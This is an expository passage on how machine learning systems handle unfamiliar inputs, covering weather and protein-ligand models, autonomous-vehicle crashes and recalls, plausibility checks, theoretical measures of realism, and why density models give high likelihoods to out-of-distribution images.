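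Hakim and Masanam compared these results with theory and earlier studies, without running the same experiments on a physics-based model, and they claim only qualitative agreement. Sun and colleagues also point out that the disturbances were strange but not extreme. The outcomes probably differed because Pangu-Weather had learned how neighbouring parts of the atmosphere affect one another, and those relations still held in the artificial scenes. FourCastNet's training data had no examples of how an intense tropical storm develops.

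An ordinary-looking starting point can also lead to an unfamiliar storm. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the weather before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In a weather model, the changes they found turned Fiona towards the US East Coast on a track like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, which might address the gap that Sun and colleagues found. But the search can also produce storms that depend on errors in the weather model, so it would be wise to check them with an independent physical simulation before training on them.

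### Drug molecules in ruined binding sites

A drug usually works by settling into a pocket on a protein, its binding site. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the ones lining the pocket hold the drug molecule in place through their shapes and electric charges. Recent networks predict the shape of the protein and the position of the molecule together. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms of its measured position in 80.5% of cases, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the distance is an average over the molecule's atoms.)

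Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such accuracy reflects physics. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the molecule ATP in CDK2, a protein that binds it. One version used glycine, which has almost no side chain. Another used phenylalanine, a bulky, water-repelling amino acid that should fill the pocket. A third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity. In a separate test, they kept the protein unchanged and replaced ATP's negatively charged end with a positively charged group.

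The researchers gave each version to four predictors: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. As a check, they ran physical simulations to estimate how often the molecule would stay bound.

| Change | Time bound in simulation | Where the predictors put the molecule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the pocket, 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms from its measured position |
| Glycine | 42% | In the pocket, in nearly the same position, for all four |
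| Phenylalanine | 0% | Entirely in the pocket for two, shifted but still near it for the others |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | Still in the original pocket |
| Positive charge on ATP | 0% | Almost unchanged for all four |

The glycine result is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears, because ATP also stayed in the pocket 42% of the time in the simulation. The results for the other three changes are much stronger evidence. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

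All four predictors had CDK2 with ATP in their training data, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 bound to a molecule that wasn't in the training data. Three of the four predictors placed the molecule correctly, and all three kept it in nearly the same position after every change to the pocket.

They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–molecule pairs. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after they ruined the pocket. Its confidence score was little help in detecting these errors. Among predictions scoring above 80, which counts as high confidence, between 42% and 52% still had the molecule in its original position, compared with 78% for unaltered proteins. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* also reports failures of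 confidence scores on mutated proteins.

The predictors were somewhat sensitive to chemistry. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule one by one, which gradually stops it from binding, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom slowly moved it out of its pocket. Chai-1 moved it out after the first group, which Masters and colleagues count as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the molecule was still bound 81% of the time at that point, so Chai-1 seems to have reacted too early.

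Part of the problem may come from the predictors' input. Besides the amino acid chain, most of them use related proteins and known structures found by a search program. Masters and colleagues think the search very likely returns the same results for a protein with 11 changes as for the original. If so, much of the network's input still describes a working pocket.

### The Tempe crash

Driving systems often use a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class such as road, car or person. The class probabilities at each pixel sum to one, so a network with no class for sofas has to label a sofa on the road as one of its existing classes. The vehicle will probably still avoid the sofa if the network labels it "car", but may drive into it if the label is "road".

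Adding a class for unknown objects doesn't solve this by itself. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what it did in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

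| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
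| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her. It also treated every object classed as "other" as stationary, so its label for unknown objects made it less likely to predict that she would step into the car's path.

Even after the software detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second, by design. By then it was too late to avoid her, and the software wasn't designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed.

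The classifier handled the scene poorly, but pedestrians and bicycles were both familiar classes, and it's unclear whether the combination was missing from its training data. The planning faults matter more. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

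### Recent investigations

Official records from 2026 contain no clear case in which investigators identified an unusual scene as the sole cause. The closest is a recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in April and drove into planned freeway construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the report gave the cause as failing to recognise the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only failing to recognise the zones is a perception failure, and unfamiliar input may not have caused it, since roadworks are common.

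In other cases, the car recognized a possible hazard but still drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down but did not stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another car, in Austin, that stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

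Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, includes a program that should detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the camera images and alert the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that program fails to do so. The inquiry covers about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The regulator describes these visibility conditions as "relatively common", so the degraded images are realistic inputs. Just Auto reports that, in several of the crashes, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

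### What plausibility checks could have caught

A plausibility check is a hand-written rule for catching inputs or outputs that can't be right. The simplest checks set a range of allowed values. In a CT scan, air should have a value of about −1,000 and water 0. Before a scan reaches a diagnostic network, a hospital's software can reject it if the air around the patient has a value near 0. This catches a badly converted file, but not a correctly recorded scan of a disease that was missing from the training data.

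A range check on FourCastNet's inputs would have caught only some of its failures. A rule that flagged tropical pressures below 988 hPa would have caught forecasts that started after the storm had passed that limit, but missed those that started earlier, while the storm was weaker. The same rule applied to the forecasts would have raised an alarm once the predicted pressure fell below 988 hPa, but wouldn't have shown that the real storm would become much stronger. A rule based on the lowest pressure anywhere in the training data would have helped little, because storms outside the tropics had reached pressures as low as those of Category 5 storms.

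Other checks use physical laws. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds in a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

Here $Z$ is the height of a constant-pressure surface, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed around it, $g$ gravitational acceleration and $f$ a number that represents the Earth's rotation. At 20 degrees latitude and 100 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 40 metres per second requires the surface to rise by about 1.8 metres per kilometre. If a forecast has the same wind but a much flatter surface, its wind and pressure are inconsistent.

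When Sun and colleagues applied this check, the storms in ERA5 passed, but the forecasts failed within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not the training data had included strong storms. The check correctly identified the forecasts as physically inconsistent, but it couldn't distinguish the useful ones from the dangerously wrong ones. A similar check on inputs would have rejected the low-pressure system without winds that Hakim and Masanam gave to Pangu-Weather, even though the network handled it well.

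For drug molecules, Masters and colleagues suggest counting overlapping atoms and checking whether electric charges attract or repel. Counting overlaps would have caught several of the structures with bulky or dissimilar amino acids. It would have missed the positively charged version of ATP, which had no overlaps, but the charge check should have caught it. Masters and colleagues also recommend repeating predictions with different random seeds and running more computationally intensive energy calculations.

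In driving, the most useful checks compare sensors with one another and with their own earlier readings. In Tempe, radar classified the woman as a vehicle, and 0.4 seconds later lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classified her as unknown. A real object doesn't keep turning from a vehicle into something else and back, so a rule that flagged repeated changes in classification could have caught the problem more than two seconds before impact. Tesla has had fewer sensors to compare since 2021, when it began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone.

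An alarm also needs a safe response. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began.

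## What does it mean for an input to be realistic?

Hand-written plausibility checks catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. A general measure of realism would score any input, including those with faults nobody anticipated. Although generative models now produce very realistic pictures, Theis (2024) argues in *What makes an image realistic?* that machine learning has no reliable measure of this kind, and works out what a correct one would look like.

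Theis, too, defines realism relative to a process, represented by a probability distribution $P$. A handwritten digit is realistic among MNIST digits but unrealistic among natural photographs. However, the usual ways of scoring an input's realism fail even when $P$ is known exactly.

### High probability is the wrong test

An input can be unrealistic even if $P$ gives it a higher probability than any other input. Suppose a program simulates a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and prints 20 tosses. The probability of 20 heads is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. The probability of any particular sequence with 12 heads and 8 tails is $0.6^{12} \times 0.4^{8}$, or about 1 in 700,000. Anyone who saw 20 heads would suspect a bug, even though it is the most probable sequence and about 26 times as probable as any particular sequence with 12 heads.

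The program usually prints a sequence with close to 12 heads because there are so many such sequences. There are 125,970 sequences with exactly 12 heads, and together they have a probability of 18%.

Counting the heads would catch this bug, so we might measure the probability of some feature of the input instead of the input itself. But a count misses every fault that leaves the number of heads unchanged, such as strict alternation between heads and tails from a fair coin. And if we keep adding features, as Theis points out, we eventually reject every input. For example, a feature could be whether the output equals one particular sequence. A fair coin produces any given sequence of 20 tosses with a probability of about one in a million, so this test would reject that sequence with great confidence, and running such a test for every sequence would reject them all.

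### Density depends on the coordinates

Continuous data have a further problem, because a density is a probability per unit of volume and the volume depends on how someone chose to record the data. If $y$ is an invertible function of $x$, the two densities are related by

$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|^{-1}$$

The density falls where the function spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

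Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, which could describe the waiting time $x$ between clicks of a Geiger counter. Its density is $e^{-x}$, so a wait close to zero has a density about 20 times that of a wait of 3. If the counter instead records $y = e^{-x}$, which contains the same information, the density of $y$ is 1 everywhere, so all waits look equally ordinary. If it records $e^{-2x}$, the density becomes $e^{x}/2$, and a wait of 3 has about 20 times the density of a wait close to zero.

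Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, generalise this. They argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input is anomalous shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent formats it is stored in. Density violates this principle, because a change of coordinates can turn it into any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Stretching the last coordinate of the data by a factor of $p(x)/s(x)$ at each point divides the density $p(x)$ by that factor, which leaves $s(x)$. A suitable change of coordinates can therefore give anomalies high densities and ordinary inputs low ones.

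Le Lan and Dinh show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. So a designer who requires the data to follow a standard bell curve in the new coordinates still can't control which inputs end up in its centre.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that nobody chose pixel values so that density would track realism, though they accept that nobody stores photographs in coordinates designed to mislead a detector. Pixel values, they point out, already reflect many design choices made for other reasons, such as how manufacturers tune sensors and how software shrinks images. Their example is an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with about one white pixel in a thousand. The near-black colours fill a region of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones, so the two groups have the same density.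 A perfect density model would flag a few pixels in one particular dark grey but not the white pixels, which a viewer notices first.

The argument assumes that the density is positive everywhere, since no stretching can raise a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh defend this assumption by noting that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes every density positive. The argument also doesn't apply directly to discrete data such as text, because relabelling the possible values leaves their probabilities unchanged, though the choice of units, such as how to divide text into pieces, still matters. Nor does it show how well pixel density works on a given dataset. That has to be tested experimentally, and density models have rated some unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones.

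### Typical samples

Since the most probable sequence isn't representative, we could instead look for inputs whose probability is about what $P$ usually produces. The quantity $-\log_2 P(x)$ measures in bits how surprising an input is, and its average under $P$ is the entropy. For $N$ independent tosses, with an entropy of $H$ bits each, the typical set contains the sequences that satisfy

$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H\right| < \delta$$

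for some small $\delta$. As $N$ grows, the law of large numbers makes the probability that a random sample falls in this set approach one.

The 60% coin has an entropy of 0.971 bits per toss, or 19.4 bits for 20 tosses. If we allow a difference of up to 3 bits from that total, the typical set contains every sequence with 7 to 17 heads, which covers 99% of what the program prints.

| Sequence | Probability | Surprise | Typical? |
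|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heads | 1 in 27,000 | 14.7 bits | No |
| HTHHTHHTTHHHTHTHHTHT | 1 in 700,000 | 19.4 bits | Yes |
| 12 heads, then 8 tails | 1 in 700,000 | 19.4 bits | Yes |
| 20 tails | 1 in 91 million | 26.4 bits | No |

With a biased coin, typicality can correctly exclude 20 heads, but it accepts 12 heads followed by 8 tails, which looks just as suspicious. With a fair coin, it excludes nothing, not even 20 heads, because every sequence of 20 tosses has a surprise of exactly 20 bits.

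Theis also considers images of noise, in which each pixel value comes independently from a bell curve. The density of such an image depends only on its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For an image with 3,072 values and a standard bell curve, the length is nearly always between 53 and 58. A flat image in which every value is 1 has a length of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, so it is typical even though it looks nothing like noise. Almost any photograph also becomes typical if its contrast is adjusted to give it a length in this range.

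Being typical is therefore necessary for realism, except for the rare sample that falls outside the typical set by chance, but it isn't sufficient. Le Lan and Dinh add that typicality, like density, depends on the choice of coordinates. Under weak conditions, a change of coordinates can spread any distribution evenly over a cube, where every point has the same density and so passes the typicality test.

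### Why divergences suit collections better

A divergence measures how far one distribution $Q$ is from another distribution $P$. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\,\|\,P] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

which is zero only if $Q$ and $P$ are identical. Divergences have been much more useful than probability or typicality for judging generative models. If the divergence between a model's pictures and real photographs is zero, nobody can distinguish the two, however many they look at.

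However, a single picture has no $Q$ of its own, because it could have come from many different distributions. Suppose a faulty generator produces the same excellent photograph every time. The generator's output distribution diverges very far from the distribution of photographs, even though nothing is wrong with the photograph itself.

One way to compare a single image with a collection of photographs is to cut them all into patches and compare the average features of the image's patches with those of the collection's. Theis notes that similar methods have shown promise for measuring image quality, but a realistic image's average can differ from the collection's. For example, most patches in a photograph of a clear sky are plain blue.

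### Comparing a process with its alternatives

According to Theis, probability and typicality fail because they describe how $x$ would look if it came from $P$, whereas we want to know how plausible it is that $x$ came from $P$, given how it looks. To judge that, we need some idea of where else $x$ might have come from.

Suppose one coin-tossing program in a million has a bug that makes it print only heads, and the others simulate a fair coin. A working program prints 20 heads with probability $2^{-20}$, also about one in a million. So after seeing 20 heads, we should think the program is about as likely to be broken as working. Another bug might make a program print one particular jumbled sequence every time, but that bug would have to specify all 20 tosses, so we should expect it to be much rarer.

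The universal critic applies this reasoning to every alternative that a computer could simulate. Each program is a finite string of bits, so we can list all the distributions that programs can compute as $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3$ and so on. Give each a weight $\pi_n$ that is larger for shorter programs, and combine them into one mixture:

$$S(x) = \sum_n \pi_n\,Q_n(x)$$

We now have two hypotheses, that $x$ came from $P$ and that it came from $S$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, says that the best test for a given rate of false alarms is to compare the ratio $S(x)/P(x)$ with a threshold. Taking the logarithm gives

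$$U(x) = \log S(x) - \log P(x)$$

A result from algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly programs can describe data, simplifies this. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on $x$, $-\log_2 S(x)$ equals the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. The score becomes

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to store $x$ with a code designed for $P$, and $K(x)$ is the number of bits in the shortest description of $x$ of any kind. A large $U$ means that some other description of $x$ is much shorter than the one designed for $P$, which is evidence that $x$ didn't come from $P$.

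For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits. If the shortest program that prints 1,000 heads is 50 bits long, $U$ is 950. Almost every jumbled sequence has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits, so its $U$ is close to zero or negative. $U$ is also high for 600 heads followed by 400 tails from the 60% coin, because that sequence is typical but has a very short description.

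The same reasoning separates rare inputs from unrealistic ones. A photograph of a child running across a motorway is improbable, so $-\log_2 P(x)$ is high. An alternative process that photographed only such scenes would make it more probable, but specifying that process also takes bits. If one photograph in ten million shows such a scene, the alternative saves only about 23 bits, which is probably fewer than it takes to specify. The photograph's $U$ therefore stays low.

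### What the universal critic guarantees

The score has a strict limit on false alarms. If no valid program is the beginning of another, then $\sum_x 2^{-K(x)} \leq 1$, and so

$$\sum_x P(x)\,2^{U(x)} = \sum_x 2^{-K(x)} \leq 1$$

The average of $2^{U}$ over genuine samples from $P$ is therefore at most 1, so the probability that a genuine sample scores 20 bits or more is at most $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

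The score is also nearly as sensitive as any test designed for a particular fault. For any computable alternative $Q$ with weight $\pi_Q$,

$$U(x) \geq \log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} - \log\frac{1}{\pi_Q}$$

because $S(x)$ is at least $\pi_Q Q(x)$. The last term is the price of not knowing the fault in advance. It is small for simple faults, so the critic catches flat images and images of random noise. (Noise itself has no short description, but the process that generates it does.)

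Complicated faults can go unnoticed in a single input. Theis gives the example of a generator that has memorised its training photographs. Describing this generator would require listing all the photographs, so the critic accepts any single picture from the generator, and we would too.

Scoring several inputs together solves this, because the penalty $\log(1/\pi_Q)$ is subtracted only once. For a batch of $B$ independent inputs from $Q$, the average total score is at least $B \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\,\|\,P] - \log(1/\pi_Q)$. Suppose a camera fault takes 1,000 bits to describe and each affected picture provides 50 bits of evidence on average. For one picture, this lower bound is −950 bits, which is too low to be useful, but for a batch of 30 it is 500 bits. As the batch grows, the score per picture approaches the divergence, so the universal critic works for both single inputs and whole collections.

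### Why nobody can compute it

To find the shortest program that outputs $x$, we would have to run every shorter program and check that none outputs $x$. Some of these programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them. $K$ is therefore uncomputable, and so is $U$.

The length of any program that outputs $x$ is still an upper bound on $K(x)$, which gives a lower bound on $U(x)$. We can therefore find evidence that an input is unrealistic, but we can't prove that it is realistic, because there might always be a shorter program. Even ordinary image compressors provide such a bound, and researchers have used them to correct density scores.

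Another practical problem is that $K$ depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts $K$ by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the whole score for a short input such as 20 tosses. Using the critic also requires knowing $P$. Theis considers it reasonable to assume a good approximation, given how powerful generative models have become. But any error in the estimate of $\log P(x)$ changes $U(x)$ by the same amount, and a model can generate convincing pictures while assigning inaccurate probabilities to unfamiliar ones.

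### Algorithmic realism in compression

An uncomputable score can still be useful in a proof. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) used one in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* to explain a puzzle in lossy compression, which saves space by storing only an approximation of the data. The reconstruction should be close to the original and also look realistic, without blur or blocky patterns.

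Earlier theory usually defined realism by a divergence between the distributions of originals and reconstructions. Under that definition, the best possible compression requires the sender and receiver to share many random bits, but nobody has found this necessary in practice.

Hamdi and colleagues replace the divergence with critics that score individual reconstructions or batches of them. They define a critic as any function $\delta$ for which the average of $2^{\delta(x)}$ over genuine data is at most 1, the same condition that limits the universal critic's false alarms. One critic measures the longest run of heads in $n$ coin tosses, which should be about $\log_2 n$ if the coin is fair, or about 10 for 1,000 tosses. People who make up "random" sequences tend to keep the runs too short, so this critic can detect a fake even if it has the right number of heads.

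They prove that a compression scheme with no randomness can keep the expected score of every computable critic bounded as the data get longer, while compressing as well as the earlier theory allows. The proof builds the list of possible reconstructions by drawing them from the distribution of the originals, so each one is realistic. The universal critic is uncomputable, but the compressor never has to compute it. The critic plays the same role as the attacker with unlimited computing power in a proof about encryption, because a scheme that satisfies the universal critic also satisfies every weaker one.

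The result holds as long as the batch size grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the data. If the batch grows faster than the number of possible sequences, the critics effectively have access to the whole distribution, the requirement becomes equivalent to the divergence, and shared randomness is useful again. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of 100 bits, so no human could inspect a batch that large.

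This is a plausible explanation of the puzzle, but it is less useful for measuring the realism of real photographs. The main theorem concerns long sequences of independent symbols, whereas neighbouring pixels depend strongly on one another. Hamdi and colleagues argue that the theorem extends to other sources. The bound can also differ between critics, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a low score from any particular critic on data of a given length.

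### Which alternatives should a practical judge consider?

Anyone judging realism in practice has to replace the mixture of all computable distributions with something smaller. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios, which divide the density of ordinary inputs by that of an explicit background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio doesn't depend on the format of the data. But choosing the background distribution requires guessing how anomalies are distributed.

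Plain density scoring also relies on this guess, because it is equivalent to a density ratio whose background is uniform over the chosen coordinates. For photographs, this means comparing $P$ with a process that picks every pixel value uniformly at random, which is a poor model of camera faults.

Theis finds some support for ratios in a method that builds 3D scenes using a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from corrupted data. The method adjusts a scene until the model assigns high probability to pictures of it, given a caption. This alone produced blurry scenes. The results were best when the method also strongly penalised pictures that had high probability without the caption, which is roughly equivalent to using the ratio of a picture's probability under one kind of picture to its probability under a large mixture of others. That fits the theory, but the penalty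 may also help because it makes the scene match its caption more closely.

The choice of alternatives should depend on what could plausibly go wrong. For a road camera, they might include images affected by a dirty lens, a failing sensor or heavy compression, and images from a simulator. A short list makes the score easier to compute and more sensitive to the listed faults, but the score can miss other faults. These gaps matter most when someone is searching for inputs that get a good score. Theis notes that the weaknesses of a realism measure often appear only when an optimiser exploits them. Similarly, evolutionary algorithms have found meaningless pictures that classifiers label with high confidence.

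### Should human perception count?

Theis defines realism by what an ideal observer would conclude, and hopes that human judgments will roughly agree because people face a similar task. The definition could account for human limitations by leaving out the alternatives that people can't recognise. Theis also argues that scoring batches models human judgment better than scoring single images, since people who rate images usually see many in a row and would soon notice if a generator's output was repetitive.

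Compressed images are meant for human viewers, so a fault that no viewer can see hardly matters. Human perception is a much worse standard for neural network inputs, because people may see nothing wrong with an adversarial image that completely changes a network's answer.

An ideal observer such as the universal critic can be too strict. A short program generates the fog in ImageNet-C, so the critic could in principle detect it even if it looked perfect to every driver. The images can still be useful for testing a network if the traces the critic detects don't affect the network's answers, but a realism score can't show whether they do.

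## Why do density models rate some unfamiliar images as likely?

Even an exact probability density is a poor test of realism, and in practice the density is only a trained network's estimate. Some of these networks assign a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to the pictures of animals and vehicles they were trained on.

### How density models score an input

A normalizing flow is a density model built around an invertible function $f$, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ of the same length. Training adjusts $f$ so that the training pictures turn into something like random noise, in which each number follows a standard bell curve. To generate a picture, the flow draws noise and applies $f$ in reverse. The likelihood of a picture is given by

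$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log-density of the noise at $z$. The second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or shrinks the space around $x$. The Jacobian $\partial f/\partial x$ is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ multiplies a small volume around $x$.

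Suppose the data are single numbers scattered around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the flow has learned $f(x) = 2(x-5)$. An input of 5 maps to 0, where the bell curve has a density of 0.40. Since $f$ stretches distances by a factor of 2, the input's density is twice that, 0.80. An input of 6 maps to 2, where the bell curve has a density of 0.054, so the input's density is 0.11.

Computing the determinant of a 3,072 × 3,072 table for every picture would be slow. Popular flows such as RealNVP and Glow avoid this with coupling layers. Each layer leaves some of the values, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged, and a network uses them to compute a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for each of the other values, $x_{\text{change}}$:

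$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\cdot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

The layer then adds the sum of its scales $s$ to the log-likelihood.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each value in a picture from the values before it in a fixed order, so the likelihood is a product of conditional probabilities, $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each picture as coming from a random code $z$, which a decoder network turns into a distribution over pictures. The likelihood averages over all codes, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so researchers use a second network to sample codes that could have produced $x$, then calculate a lower bound or an estimate from those codes.

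### House numbers outrank the training data

A density model that works as intended should give a strange input a low likelihood, and a classifier could then refuse to label it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. They tested it by training Glow on CIFAR-10 and, separately, on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

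| Glow trained on | Test pictures from the same set | Unfamiliar set | One uniform colour | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per picture, which makes the density about $2^{3300}$ times as high for the house numbers. The whole range of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upwards, so a few outliers can't explain the gap. Glow rated random noise as extremely unlikely, so the failure doesn't extend to every strange input.

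Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with other datasets. Glow trained on CelebA assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to its own training data, and Glow trained on ImageNet did the same for SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN and a VAE also failed on both pairs in the table. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed the result. Stopping training early would not have helped either, since the gap was there throughout training.

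The effect disappears when the two datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood, and Glow trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) measured both directions with another kind of flow, using low likelihood to flag out-of-distribution images. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.063, which is far worse than guessing, while the reverse had an AUROC of 0.987.

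### The models never generate these pictures

The high likelihoods are more puzzling because a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, as Kamkari and colleagues point out. Its samples look much more like the training data.

They also found that many models give their own samples lower likelihoods than unfamiliar pictures. For example, a flow trained on MNIST gives real digits higher likelihoods than clothing (AUROC 1.000), but it gives clothing higher likelihoods than the digits it generates (AUROC 0.007).

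These flows clearly don't match their training distribution, because an exact match would give real pictures and the flow's own samples the same range of likelihoods. But the poor match can't fully explain why unfamiliar images get high likelihoods. A flow's density is, by definition, the exact density of its own samples, and the CIFAR-10 flow still almost always gives house numbers higher likelihoods than its own samples (AUROC 0.014).

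### Similar averages, smaller variance

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them.

Suppose a model's density is a standard bell curve, so the log-density of an input $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/2$. Inputs drawn from this curve have an average $x^2$ of 1, so their log-density averages 0.5 below the constant. Inputs with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 average only 0.125 below it, so the model rates them as more likely. A model fitted to the narrower data would rate the wider data as less likely.

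To extend this to pictures, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-density around the shared mean $x_0$ by a quadratic function. If $p^*$ is the training distribution and $q$ the unfamiliar one, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

Here $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log-density, $\Sigma$ is the matrix of the pixel values' variances and covariances, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. At a peak, the curvature is negative, so a smaller variance raises the likelihood.

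They worked this out for a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every input. In ordinary Glow, SVHN's advantage came from the Jacobian term, while its noise density was slightly lower than that of CIFAR-10. The modified version removes the Jacobian term's influence, but SVHN still came out ahead. For this version the predicted difference is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

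The three numbers are CIFAR-10's variance minus SVHN's in each colour channel, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the $\alpha$s depend on the flow's weights. Since none of the terms can be negative, the predicted likelihood is higher for SVHN whatever the weights are.

Two further results fit this explanation. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, and a flow trained on it assigned higher likelihoods to all three lower-variance datasets than to ImageNet. Moving every pixel value towards middle grey, which reduces the variance, also raised the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

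Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is crude. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) argues that the approximation assumes the two terms of a flow's likelihood stay consistent across datasets, when they differ a lot. A quadratic log-density also describes a single bell curve, whereas many datasets form separate clusters.

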